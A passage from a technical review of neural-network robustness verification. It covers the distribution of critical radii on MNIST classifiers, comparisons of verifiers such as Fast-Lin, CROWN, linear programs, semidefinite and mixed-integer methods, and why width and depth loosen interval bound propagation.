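| 0.10 | 35% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 1% |

The second column has the flat start and steep middle. The first has hardly any flat stretch, and its much heavier tail is too heavy to be right. Bosman and colleagues plot the curve of relu_4_1024 only up to 0.2, where the fit still has 16% of images robust, but only 0.1% survived their PGD attack at that radius. The fit also implies a mean critical radius of 0.12, while the measured mean is 0.073.

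A different choice of m and s doesn't fix the mismatch. A log-normal that matches both the 66% at 0.04 and the mean of 0.073 would predict 98% at 0.012, where the measured share is 93%, and 4% at 0.2, where almost no images survive the attack. More images fail at small radii, and fewer at large radii, than a log-normal predicts. Only six or seven images fail by 0.012, so part of the mismatch may be chance, but relu_9_200 also has more very small radii than expected. Its smallest recorded critical radius is 0.003, and under the log-normal in the table, the chance of finding any radius below 0.005 among its 95 images is less than one in 10,000.

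The log-normal describes the middle of the curve reasonably well, but it may be unreliable for the few most fragile images and for radii at which few images are still certified.

### How strong is the evidence for a log-normal?

The evidence comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the proposed one. With about 95 images, the test rejects the proposed curve at the usual 5% level only if the gap exceeds 14 percentage points. It is least sensitive at the two ends of the curve, where the fit above fails. The 14-point threshold is also too lenient if the proposed curve was fitted by estimating its median and spread from the same images.

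For five of the networks, Bosman and colleagues computed critical radii for a larger sample, another 400 training images. The new curves closely resembled the old ones, but the test now rejected the log-normal. They attribute the rejection to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of values on a grid. They are partly right. With 400 images the test's threshold is about 7 points, and rounding radii down to steps of 0.002 can shift the curve of the most tightly clustered network, net_256x2, by about 6 points. For relu_9_200 the shift is at most about 3 points, so rounding alone is a less convincing explanation there. A simpler explanation is that the log-normal is an approximation whose errors become detectable with more images.

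An earlier paper, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed a normal distribution instead. It tested the radii of 100 correctly classified images and reported that they were normally distributed for 25 of 34 networks. That count is too high, since at least 12 of the p-values it lists fall below its threshold of 0.05. Its radii also came from an incomplete verifier, so for most networks they are provable radii and may be well below the critical ones. On the one small network where it computed both, the provable radii ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact ones (excluding images for which the verifier proved nothing), and neither set passed the normality test.

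Bosman and colleagues say that their result contradicts this paper, but 100 images are hardly enough to show which shape is right. For relu_9_200, normal and log-normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviation give curves that are never more than about 10 points apart, which is within the test's 14-point tolerance. A normal distribution can't be exactly right, because it would give about 3% of this network's images a negative critical radius. The two studies also measured different radii on different networks, and both shapes may be rough approximations of one in between.

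Critical radii could plausibly be close to log-normal. If the margin changed linearly around an image, the critical radius would equal the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, and this ratio would be log-normal if the two quantities were independent and log-normal. Bosman and colleagues point to earlier findings that gradients in ordinarily trained networks are close to log-normal, but leave open how this affects critical radii. The overall distribution may still deviate from a log-normal, because Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions usually differ significantly between the ten digits, and a mixture of log-normals with different medians is not in general log-normal.

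The log-normal may still be useful where an approximate answer is enough. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues used it in *Robustness Margin* to estimate the radius at which a chosen share of images, such as 95%, is still robust. With the log-normal assumption, they needed about 100 images to tell which of two networks was more robust by this measure, compared with at least 200 without it. The confidence intervals from the log-normal method usually overlapped the reference value, which suggests that the error at that point of the curve is tolerable for comparing networks.

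Bosman and colleagues also examined two ordinarily trained convolutional networks, and the test rejected a log-normal distribution for both. These data are poorer because the verifier hit time or memory limits on more than three quarters of the test images, leaving a gap between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius found unsafe. The gap averaged 0.012 for one network and 0.016 for the other, so part of the measured shape comes from the verifier's limits. The two networks also kept more accuracy at large radii, with 21.3% and 10.8% of images still labelled correctly under a PGD attack at 0.2, compared with 0.1% for relu_4_1024.

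### Training images, test images and other networks

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the curves for training and test images in any of the twelve networks. However, each set had just under 100 images, so the curves would have to differ by almost 20 points at some radius to be significant. The mean critical radius was lower on test images for ten networks and equal for the other two, with an average difference of about 0.004. This may mean that networks are slightly more robust on the images they learned from, but the ten results are not independent, because all the networks used nearly the same images. The first 100 test images may also be a little harder than the first 100 training images.

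The study also compared the order in which images fail. For each pair of networks, it computed the Spearman correlation of the critical radii, which is 1 if the images have the same order in both networks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. The correlation tended to be higher between networks of similar design. On training images, it was 0.82 for relu_6_100 and relu_6_200, but 0.18 for net and relu_4_1024.

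Some digits are therefore fragile for most networks, perhaps because they resemble another digit, but much of the ranking of images by robustness depends on the network. A correlation of 0.39 means that one network's ranking accounts for only about 15% of the variation in another's, so two networks with identical curves could fail on quite different images. For some pairs of networks, the correlation was much lower on test images than on training images (0.27 versus 0.74 for relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, for example). Bosman and colleagues infer that training makes networks similarly robust on the images they were all trained on, but not on new ones.

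### The shape after adversarial training

Adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data, changes the shape as well as the position of the curve. Bosman and colleagues retrained relu_4_1024 and nn in two ways. One used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step, with a radius of 0.2. The other used PGD with a radius of 0.3. The results for relu_4_1024 were:

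| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy at 0.2 | Attack accuracy at 0.3 | Mean critical radius, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.073 |
| FGSM, radius 0.2 | 97.8% | 64.7% | 15.4% | 0.244 |
| PGD, radius 0.3 | 78.2% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 0.290 |

The ordinary network has lost nearly all its accuracy by a radius of 0.2. Under attack, the FGSM-trained network loses about 33 points up to its training radius and another 49 points in the next 0.1. The PGD-trained network starts much lower but loses only 15 points by 0.3. Its mean critical radius is 0.290, so few images can have radii far above 0.3, and most of the remaining loss must come soon after that. The result is a long, gentle slope followed by a drop near the training radius, unlike a log-normal curve, which falls early and has a slow tail.

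The formal test also rejected the log-normal in seven of the eight combinations of design, training method and image set. The exception was the PGD-trained relu_4_1024 on training images. Time and memory limits affected about a third of the test images for these networks, but the average distance between the proved and the broken radius was only 0.003, too small to create a shelf this long.

Critical radii rose across the whole set of images, not only for the most fragile ones. For nn, the mean critical radius on training images rose from 0.030 to 0.188 after retraining with FGSM and to 0.270 with PGD. The ordinarily trained nn is a weak baseline, with a test accuracy of 75.7%, and both retrained versions were also more accurate on clean images. Its gain therefore reflects both the adversarial examples and a better training run.

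## How much of the drop comes from the verifier rather than the network?

The verifier's share of the drop depends on how well the verifier suits the network. If the verifier relies on linear relaxation and the network was not trained for that relaxation, most of the early drop can come from the verifier. If the verifier suits the network, most of the drop comes from the network, at least up to the training radius.

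To measure the verifier's share, researchers keep the network fixed and change the verifier. At any radius, the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy has two parts:

attack − certified = (attack − robust) + (robust − certified).

An image that the attack fails to break and the verifier fails to certify either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is robust but lacks a proof. Only a complete verifier that finishes can separate the two groups exactly. A second incomplete verifier still helps, because every extra image it certifies must be robust.

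### Early comparisons

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin and compared its provable radii with exact ones on two tiny MNIST networks. Both radii are averages over 100 test images, with one rival digit picked at random for each image, so the exact radii are at least as large as the images' critical radii.

| Network | Fast-Lin | Linear program | Exact | Attack |
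|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 20 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Two hidden layers of 20 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |

The exact distance to the nearest adversarial example is 2.5 times the Fast-Lin radius in the first network and 3 times in the second. Robustness that Fast-Lin fails to prove accounts for 94% and 78% of the gap between its radius and the distance found by the attack. The rest of the gap arises because the attack misses closer adversarial examples. The slower linear program closes only 2% to 4% of the gap between the Fast-Lin radius and the exact distance.

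The exact values came from Reluplex, an early complete verifier that could handle only MNIST networks with fewer than 100 neurons. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin proved robustness up to an average radius of 0.031, while the attack needed an average of 0.129 to change the prediction. Weng and colleagues could not tell how much of that fourfold gap was real robustness.

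Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to answer such questions for larger networks. One of their networks had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, their verifier reached a decision on every test image. This network was trained with a linear-programming bound, which makes exact verification much easier.

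For every network and training method they tried, Tjeng and colleagues certified more images than the best earlier verifier and found adversarial examples for more images than a strong gradient attack. On their adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, 89% of the gap between the accuracy an older verifier certified and the accuracy under the attack came from images that were robust but that the older verifier could not prove robust.

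### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that choosing better straight lines around each ReLU can narrow these gaps only up to a point. Fast-Lin, CROWN and many related verifiers relax each neuron separately. For given neuron intervals, none of them can give a tighter bound than a linear program that puts the tightest possible triangle around every unstable neuron.

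Salman and colleagues then computed this best case, which took more than 22 years of processor time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary and robust training, the radii it proved were only slightly larger than those from a much faster method. The smallest perturbations PGD found that caused misclassification were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven radii. PGD may have missed smaller ones, which could explain part of the gap, but a large gap also remained where mixed-integer programming gave exact answers.

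The triangle is loose because it uses only the neuron's weighted sum, not the individual inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y), where x and y each range from −1 to 1. The sum ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle's upper line is (x + y + 2)/2. At x = 1 and y = −1, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 1. Two other constraints, output ≤ 1 + x and output ≤ 1 + y, also hold throughout these ranges, and the second forces the output to 0 at this point.

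*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a verifier that treats each neuron's output as a function of all the neuron's inputs. On networks from the ERAN toolkit, its fast version certified more images than any verifier limited to triangles could. This approach can produce exponentially many constraints per neuron, so practical verifiers select a few. Verifiers that split neurons also aren't bound by the triangle limit, and neither are semidefinite verifiers, which track products of pairs of neuron values.

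### One network under several verifiers

*Cascading Robustness Verification* compares a linear program with a semidefinite verifier on two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Grad-NN was trained to limit how steeply its output could change, and LP-NN was trained with a linear-programming bound. The semidefinite verifier needs about 35 minutes for each rival digit and five and a half hours for an average image at ε = 0.1. The paper's cascade runs the linear program first, tries the semidefinite verifier on whatever the linear program fails to certify, and counts an image as certified if either succeeds.

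The results for Grad-NN are:

| ε | Linear program | Semidefinite | Cascade | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

Every percentage is even, which fits a sample of only 50 images. At 0.15 the cascade and the attack give the same figure, so robust accuracy on these images is exactly 84%. It was between 88% and 90% at 0.10, so it fell by 4 to 6 points. The linear program's certified accuracy fell by 28 points over the same range, and at least 22 of those are due to the verifier. Between 0.20 and 0.25, robust accuracy falls by at least 26 points, while the linear program's result stays at 14%. Certified accuracy can therefore fall most steeply at quite different radii from the network's true robust accuracy.

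A small change in the semidefinite verifier can have the same effect. One reduced version certified 88% of the images at radius 0.10 and 84% at 0.15, but 42% and 0% without the constraint that a ReLU's output cannot be negative.

At 0.10, LP-NN is about as robust to attack as Grad-NN, with 88% accuracy under attack, but the linear program certifies at least 40 percentage points more of its images. That difference reflects how well the training suits the verifier. The paper's results table gives LP-NN's certified accuracy as 82%, while its text gives 88%. The table is probably right, because the cascade's reported average time is exactly 18% of the semidefinite verifier's, as expected if the linear program left 18% of the images unproved.

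At larger radii, the linear program certifies 80%, 78% and 78% of LP-NN's images, while the network's accuracy under attack is 88%, 84% and 78%. The semidefinite results for LP-NN are less reliable because they may be copies of Grad-NN's. The two sets of results match at all four radii, and the average times match to a hundredth of a minute.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Grad-NN with a verifier of intermediate strength, which keeps the triangle around each unstable neuron and adds constraints on selected products of pairs of values. At ε = 0.1, the linear program certified 12.31% of the images, the second-order cone verifier 52.31% and the semidefinite verifier 86.15%. Attack accuracy was 90%. The second-order cone verifier took 19 seconds per image.

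The linear program certifies 12.31% in the new study and 42% in the cascading study, although the method has the same name in both papers. A difference of 30 points is too large to be chance, even with small samples. The linear program also certifies nothing at 0.12 in the new study, but still certifies 14% at 0.25 in the earlier one. The implementations probably differ, perhaps in how they compute the neuron intervals. At 0.1, the linear program certifies 46 points less than the semidefinite verifier in one study and 74 points less in the other, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large in both.

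The second-order verifier also shows a steep drop on this network, from 52.31% at 0.10 to 13.85% at 0.12. The cascade still certified 84% of its sample at 0.15, so very little of that drop can come from the network.

Maleki and colleagues also tested an ordinarily trained network with two hidden layers. The linear program certified no images at 0.04, while the second-order verifier still certified 60% at 0.10. If those proofs are correct, the same 60% were also robust at 0.04, so at least 60 points of the linear program's loss by 0.04 came from the linear program rather than the network. But 60% is surprisingly high for ordinary training. According to log-normal curves fitted to two of Bosman and colleagues' networks, only 18% and 35% of correctly classified images are robust at 0.10.

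### Loose proofs or a weak network?

A low certified accuracy can also come from a poorly trained network. Maleki and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 166,406 parameters using IBP at ε = 0.1. Their verifier certified 88.33% of 300 test images at that radius. The leaderboard compiled by Li and colleagues lists 97.77% for Gowal and colleagues' IBP-trained network.

The verifier cannot account for this difference, because attack accuracy on the new network was only 88.67%, and even a perfect verifier could have certified just one more image. At a training and test radius of 0.3, the new network's certified accuracy was 71.67%, compared with 91.95% on the leaderboard. Attack accuracy was 78.33%, so at least 13.6 points of the 20.3-point gap come from the network. The other 6.7 could come from either the network or the verifier.

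The network design does not explain the low accuracy at 0.1, because Tjeng and colleagues found an exact robust accuracy of 95.62% with the same design. When Maleki and colleagues trained it on the same type of linear-programming bound, its attack accuracy at 0.1 was only 72.33%. A more likely cause is their training run, which lasted 20 epochs (passes through the training images), while Li and colleagues used 100 for a related method on MNIST. There may also be a reporting error, since all four training methods have exactly the same clean accuracy at training radii of 0.1 and 0.3, which would be rare for separately trained networks.

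These weak networks can still show how the gap changes with the radius, since each comparison uses one network. Two of them, trained at 0.1 with linear relaxations, gave these results:

| Training method | ε | α,β-CROWN | Second-order verifier | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 0.10 | 93.67% | 94.33% | 94.67% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.15 | out of memory | 8.00% | 32.00% |
| DeepPoly | 0.10 | 93.33% | 94.67% | 94.67% |
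| DeepPoly | 0.15 | out of memory | 7.33% | 34.33% |

At the training radius, certified accuracy almost matches accuracy under attack. At 0.15, the accuracy that the second-order verifier certifies for the CROWN-IBP network has fallen by 86 points. Robust accuracy must have fallen by at least 62 points, from at least 94.33% to at most 32%, so the network accounts for most of the drop. The remaining 24 points could be robustness that the verifier failed to prove or adversarial examples that the attack missed. For Grad-NN between 0.10 and 0.15, however, the verifier caused most of the drop in the linear program's certified accuracy.

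### When a steep drop is a timeout

A complete verifier with unlimited time would certify every robust image, so no incomplete verifier could beat it. When one does, the complete verifier has usually run out of time or memory. Maleki and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN 120 seconds for each property and at most 10,000 cases. They tested it on four networks trained at 0.3, all with the convolutional design described above:

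| Training method | α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.2 | Second-order, ε = 0.2 | Attack, ε = 0.2 | α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.3 | Second-order, ε = 0.3 | Attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 81.67% | 83.33% | 86.00% | 70.33% | 71.67% | 78.33% |
| CROWN-IBP | 87.33% | 88.33% | 90.00% | 83.33% | 83.33% | 85.67% |
| DeepPoly | 86.67% | 88.00% | 90.33% | 82.00% | 82.33% | 85.67% |
| Linear-programming bound | 61.00% | 61.67% | 62.67% | 48.33% | 51.00% | 51.33% |

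At a radius of 0.2, the second-order verifier leads α,β-CROWN by 0.67 to 1.67 percentage points, or two to five of the 300 images. It averaged 43 seconds per image on MNIST, against 40 for α,β-CROWN. The lead was measured under these limits, and α,β-CROWN might prove more with more time. The second-order verifier also relies on approximate numerical solvers, so a few of its borderline certificates could be wrong.

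For the network in the last row, α,β-CROWN's certified accuracy falls by 12.67 points between radii 0.2 and 0.3. According to the other two columns, the network's robust accuracy falls by at least 10.34 and at most 11.67 points, so at least one point of α,β-CROWN's drop comes from the verifier's limits.

The verifier's effect can be much larger. At ε = 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12 GiB graphics card for the two networks trained at ε = 0.1, even with smaller batches. Maleki and colleagues recorded those results as unavailable. If they had entered zeros, the curve would have fallen from about 94% to 0%, although the second-order verifier could still certify 7% to 8% of the images. Timeouts caused the near-zero certified accuracy that Mao and colleagues listed for their adversarially trained network.

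Li and colleagues did count timeouts as failures when they ran many verifiers on CIFAR-10 networks. They used 100 images, a radius of 8/255 and a limit of 60 seconds per image. Three of their fully connected networks show how the ranking of verifiers can reverse:

| Network | IBP | CROWN | Linear program | Mixed-integer program | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 neurons, adversarial training | 0% | 15% | 15% | 19% | 22% |
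| Larger, adversarial training | 0% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 23% |
| Larger still, certified training | 30% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 34% |

The complete mixed-integer verifier certifies the most images on the smallest network, as expected from theory. It certifies fewer than CROWN on the next network and none on the last, where IBP, the crudest method in the table, certifies 30%. The zeros on the last network are due to the time limit, because the slower methods could prove at least as much as IBP if they finished.

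A solver can also fail without reaching a time limit. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the semidefinite verifier's result for Grad-NN falls from 66% at radius 0.20 to 22% at 0.25. At 0.25 the linear program certifies 14% and the cascade 36%, which is the sum of the two verifiers' results. The semidefinite verifier therefore certified none of the images that the linear program certified, although its relaxation should be tighter. The paper attributes such misses to runs that did not converge. The cascade's result falls by 32 points between the two radii and the semidefinite verifier's by 44, so at least 12 points of the semidefinite verifier's drop come from failed runs.

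Rerunning the verifier with a longer time limit can show how much of a drop is due to timeouts. If certified accuracy rises at the radii where it had fallen most steeply, the shorter limit caused part of the drop. Images with known adversarial examples will stay uncertified however long the verifier runs.

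## Why would width and depth make a certificate looser?

A change to a pixel reaches the output along many paths through the network, and the effects along different paths partly cancel. A certificate is loose when the verifier's bounds leave out some of this cancellation. Extra width adds paths and extra depth multiplies them, so the bounds can leave out more. IBP bounds leave out cancellation at every layer, while linear relaxation bounds do so only at unstable neurons.

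### Cancellation in a linear network

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied this loss in deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. The whole network then equals a single matrix, so the exact output range is easy to compute. With L weight matrices, counting the output layer, and every pixel free to move by ε, the radii of the output intervals are

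true radius = |W_L ⋯ W_1| ε and IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε.

The two formulas differ only in when they take absolute values. The formula for the true radius multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel, whereas IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix entry before multiplying.

The small network from the worked example shows the effect if we leave out h3, which makes the margin 0.5h1 + 1.5h2 − 1. This network is linear as long as h1 and h2 stay on. Each input reaches the margin by two routes, and the effect of each route is the product of the weights along it.

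| Input | Route through h1 | Route through h2 | True effect | Effect in IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The true radius is 3ε and the IBP radius is 4ε. Mao and colleagues call their ratio, here 0.75, the tightness. At the point (1, 0) the margin is 1, so the critical radius is 1/3, and IBP can prove robustness only below 1/4, which is 75% of that. In a linear network, the tightness of the margin against a rival digit always equals the fraction of the safe radius against that digit that IBP can prove. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales the true and IBP radii by the same factor, so the tightness doesn't change.

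### When IBP is exact

Tightness is 1 when nothing cancels. In a network with two weight matrices, this means that all nonzero routes between a given input and output have the same sign. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, as do some networks with negative weights.

The condition is very restrictive. Mao and colleagues show that, if no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the product matrix determine all the others. A linear MNIST classifier has a product matrix of 10 rows and 784 columns, so only 793 of its 7,840 signs would be free to vary. Any two digits would need weights with the same sign at every pixel or opposite signs at every pixel. At least five of the ten digits would therefore share the same pattern of signs and differ only in the sizes of their weights. Training that pushes tightness towards 1 thus limits what the network can learn, which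 helps to explain why it tends to lower clean accuracy.

### Random weights

Before training, weights are usually random, and routes are as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, and one hidden layer has d neurons. A pixel then has d routes to each output. In units of the product of the two weights' standard deviations, a route's absolute effect averages 2/π, so IBP's total averages 2d/π.

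The true effect is the absolute value of the sum of the d products. It behaves like the distance from the starting point after d random steps, which grows like √d. Once the weights of one layer are fixed, the sum is normally distributed, and averaging over that layer gives (2/√π) × Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Dividing this by IBP's total gives the tightness:

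τ(d) = √π · Γ((d+1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)), which is close to √(π/(2d)).

Strictly, this is the ratio of the two average radii. It is about 0.28 for 20 neurons, 0.125 for 100 and 0.056 for 500, so making a layer four times as wide roughly halves the ratio. The number of pixels and the scale of the weights don't affect it.

Depth has a stronger effect. Mao and colleagues prove that with L weight matrices, the tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. ERAN's 6×100 network has five hidden layers and so six weight matrices. A linear network of the same shape with random weights has a tightness of at most 0.125³, or about 0.002.

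The true value is far lower, because the proof groups the layers in pairs and counts only the cancellation within each pair. With normally distributed weights, the average radii can be calculated exactly, and each hidden layer contributes a factor of τ(d). For five layers of 100, this gives 0.125⁵, or about 0.00003. The table compares four ways to arrange 500 hidden neurons in a linear network with random weights.

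| Hidden layers | Weight matrices | Upper bound from the proof | Exact ratio of average radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 500 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 2 of 250 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.006 |
| 5 of 100 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| 10 of 50 | 11 | 0.0002 | 0.00000003 |

For the same number of neurons, depth therefore costs IBP far more than width.

### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, the exact output range is hard to compute, and tightness varies from image to image. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local tightness, which compares how fast the true box and the IBP box start to grow as ε rises from zero. At such small radii no neuron switches on or off, so the network is linear around the image and the formulas above apply to the neurons that are on.

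With random weights, about half the hidden neurons are off. This leaves fewer routes through the network, so IBP loses less of the cancellation between them. For one wide hidden layer, the tightness is √2 (about 1.414) times that of the linear network. Simulations on MNIST gave a factor of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. If the factor applies at all five hidden layers of the 6×100 design, tightness rises from 0.00003 to about 0.0002, so the IBP box is still thousands of times too wide.

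Local tightness doesn't account for neurons that change state within the ball, so it could be inaccurate at larger radii. Mao and colleagues compared it with exact values from mixed-integer programming on small convolutional MNIST networks, trained with either IBP or PGD at ε = 0.05. The average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1. A network trained ordinarily, rather than for robustness as these were, may have many more unstable neurons at the same radius.

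### Why IBP training raises tightness

The random-weight formulas describe a network before training, and training can change the signs and sizes of the weights so that they cancel less. IBP training minimizes the ordinary loss on the clean image plus the extra loss caused by the width of the IBP box. Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss raises tightness or leaves it unchanged.

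The theorem covers linear networks with inputs between −1 and 1, a range that includes MNIST pixel values. It also assumes that tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, and that a change in the weights changes the true effects proportionally much less than the effects IBP computes. The ratio of the first proportional change to the second is small enough if it is at most 1/(1 + 4M), where M is the largest true output radius per unit of ε. For example, if a perturbation of 0.1 can move the most sensitive score by at most 1, then M is 10 and the ratio can be as large as 1/41.

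Real networks are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly. The theorem also leaves out the ordinary loss, which may lower tightness again. It explains why IBP training tends to raise tightness, but cannot be used to predict how tight a trained network will be. In the same paper's experiments on colour images, tightness reached 0.98 after IBP training at large radii and hardly changed with adversarial training.

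### Why box bounds need wide layers

A narrow layer can widen the boxes even when it keeps all the information in the data, so narrow networks may not be best for IBP, despite the results for random weights.

If every data point consists of three numbers that add up to zero, two neurons are enough to store it. The layer can keep x1 and x2, and the next layer can recover x3 as −x1 − x2. But if each number can vary by up to ε, the recovered x3 can vary by up to 2ε, because it combines the errors in x1 and x2. The perturbed numbers need not add up to zero, so two neurons no longer store them without loss. Three neurons could pass on all three numbers and keep every radius at ε.

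Mao and colleagues work out the general case for data in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. A linear layer of k neurons can store each point, and a second layer can reconstruct it perfectly. For a randomly oriented subspace and large d, the IBP radius grows on average by a factor of about 0.64k, while the radius of the smallest box containing all possible outputs grows by about 0.8√k. With k = 50, the factors are about 32 and 5.6. A layer as wide as the input could copy the input without increasing the radius.

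The box therefore grows in a narrow layer for two reasons. Even the smallest correct box expands, and IBP enlarges it further by ignoring cancellation. Extra width makes it possible to train weights that avoid both kinds of growth, but random weights don't avoid them. This is why tightness can fall with width before training, while certified accuracy improves with width after IBP training.

The argument applies only loosely to MNIST classifiers. A hidden layer of 100 neurons is much narrower than the 784-pixel input, but the network only has to tell ten digits apart. It can ignore many directions in which the pixels vary, so it may need far fewer than 784 neurons per layer.

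### How linear relaxation errors build up

Linear relaxation avoids these losses in a linear network because it combines weighted sums and convolutions exactly, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains. With CROWN or Fast-Lin, every tightness value in the table of linear networks would be 1.

Their error comes from unstable neurons. For Fast-Lin, whose two lines are parallel, the formulas of Weng and colleagues show how the gaps between the lines add up. After the verifier has substituted everything back to the input, the upper and lower linear bounds on the margin are separated by

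Σ |c| × g, summed over all unstable neurons,

where g = −lu/(u − l) is the gap between a neuron's two lines. The factor c is the weight with which the neuron's output reaches the margin, with the slopes of the later lines included. A wider layer can add more unstable neurons to the sum. A deeper network can add more terms too, and it can also increase g, because the intervals l to u in later layers already contain errors from earlier ones.

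Depth alone doesn't determine how loose a linear relaxation is, because the later weights can make an early error grow or shrink. A gap of 0.1 adds 1.6 to the final error if each of four later layers doubles it, but only about 0.006 if each layer halves it. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, bounded the total error using the widths of the regions between parallel lines and concluded that tightness can depend heavily on the trained network's configuration.

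### Why later layers seem to have more unstable neurons

Errors carried over from earlier layers can also make a stable neuron look unstable. For example, let x range from −1 to 1, with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x + 1) in the first hidden layer. A neuron in the second layer computes z = 2h1 − h2 + 1. Since h2 is always x + 1, z = 2ReLU(x) − x = |x|. This lies between 0 and 1, so the neuron is stable. But CROWN's area rule gives h1 a lower line of slope 1, so CROWN computes a range of −1 to 1 for z and treats the neuron as unstable.

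IBP produces such false alarms much faster. In a random ReLU network without bias terms, the ratio between the true spread of a neuron's weighted sum and the sum's typical size stays about the same from layer to layer, at least while the perturbation is too small to switch many neurons on or off. The IBP interval grows relative to both by a factor of about 0.8 × √(d/2) per layer, or 5.6 for layers of 100 neurons. After a few layers, nearly every interval includes zero, even though the network is no more sensitive to the perturbation than in the first layer. In a trained network, the true spread may also grow with depth, so some of the additional neurons counted as unstable may really be unstable.

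The two tiny networks of Weng and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two causes. Going from one hidden layer of 20 neurons to two lowered the average radius that Fast-Lin could prove by 26%, while the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example fell by 12%. On a logarithmic scale, a little over half of the drop in the provable radius came from the looser relaxation, and the rest came from the network itself being less robust. The comparison includes only one network of each depth, so the result could easily be due to chance.

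How much bounds loosen with depth also depends on the verifier. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) compared average lower bounds on three robustly trained MNIST networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons each. A semidefinite relaxation without intervals for the hidden neurons became loose beyond six layers. With those intervals added, it was much tighter at all three depths than a linear program that used the same intervals.

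However, no convex relaxation in common use has a fixed limit on its error. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for any number T, there is a ReLU network for which the computed output interval is more than T times as long as the true one. This holds for relaxations that treat each layer separately and for some that handle many layers jointly. The proof uses specially constructed networks, so it doesn't show how large the error is on a trained MNIST network.

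### Narrow networks can be hard to verify exactly

Earlier proofs that exact verification is NP-complete used one neuron for each variable of a logic puzzle, so they needed wide layers and left open whether narrow networks might be easy to verify. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that for ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per hidden layer, deciding whether any input gives an output of exactly zero is NP-complete. The matching certificate question, whether the output is at least 1/2 for every input, is coNP-complete.

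The proof translates a logic formula into a network. It encodes a true-or-false value for each variable in the digits of one base-4 number that uses only the digits 1 and 3. The network reads the digits one by one, checks every clause of the formula and counts those that fail. Another part of the network detects inputs that are not close to a valid code. The output is zero for some input if the formula can be satisfied, and at least 1/2 for every input if it can't. Because the network checks the clauses one after another, a longer formula makes it deeper but not wider.

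Width 1 is easy because the network's output can only rise or only fall as the input grows, and has at most 2L + 2 straight pieces for L hidden layers. Widths 2 and 3 remain open for arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, obtained the same width-4 result by a different method, for networks with four inputs whose allowed values form a box, as they do in an ℓ∞ perturbation ball. They conclude that the computation needed for certification scales with depth and not with width. That is true of their construction, where the width is fixed at 4, but the earlier hardness proofs used wide, shallow networks, so those can be hard to certify too.

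Approximate answers can be hard to guarantee too. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to get within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest adversarial change in a network with n neurons. They measured a change by the sum of all pixel changes, so their result doesn't directly cover the ℓ∞ radii used for most MNIST results.

The width-4 results imply that, unless P = NP, no verifier can be both exact and fast on every network with narrow layers. These results can't be used to predict how long a particular MNIST network will take to verify or whether its certificates will be loose.

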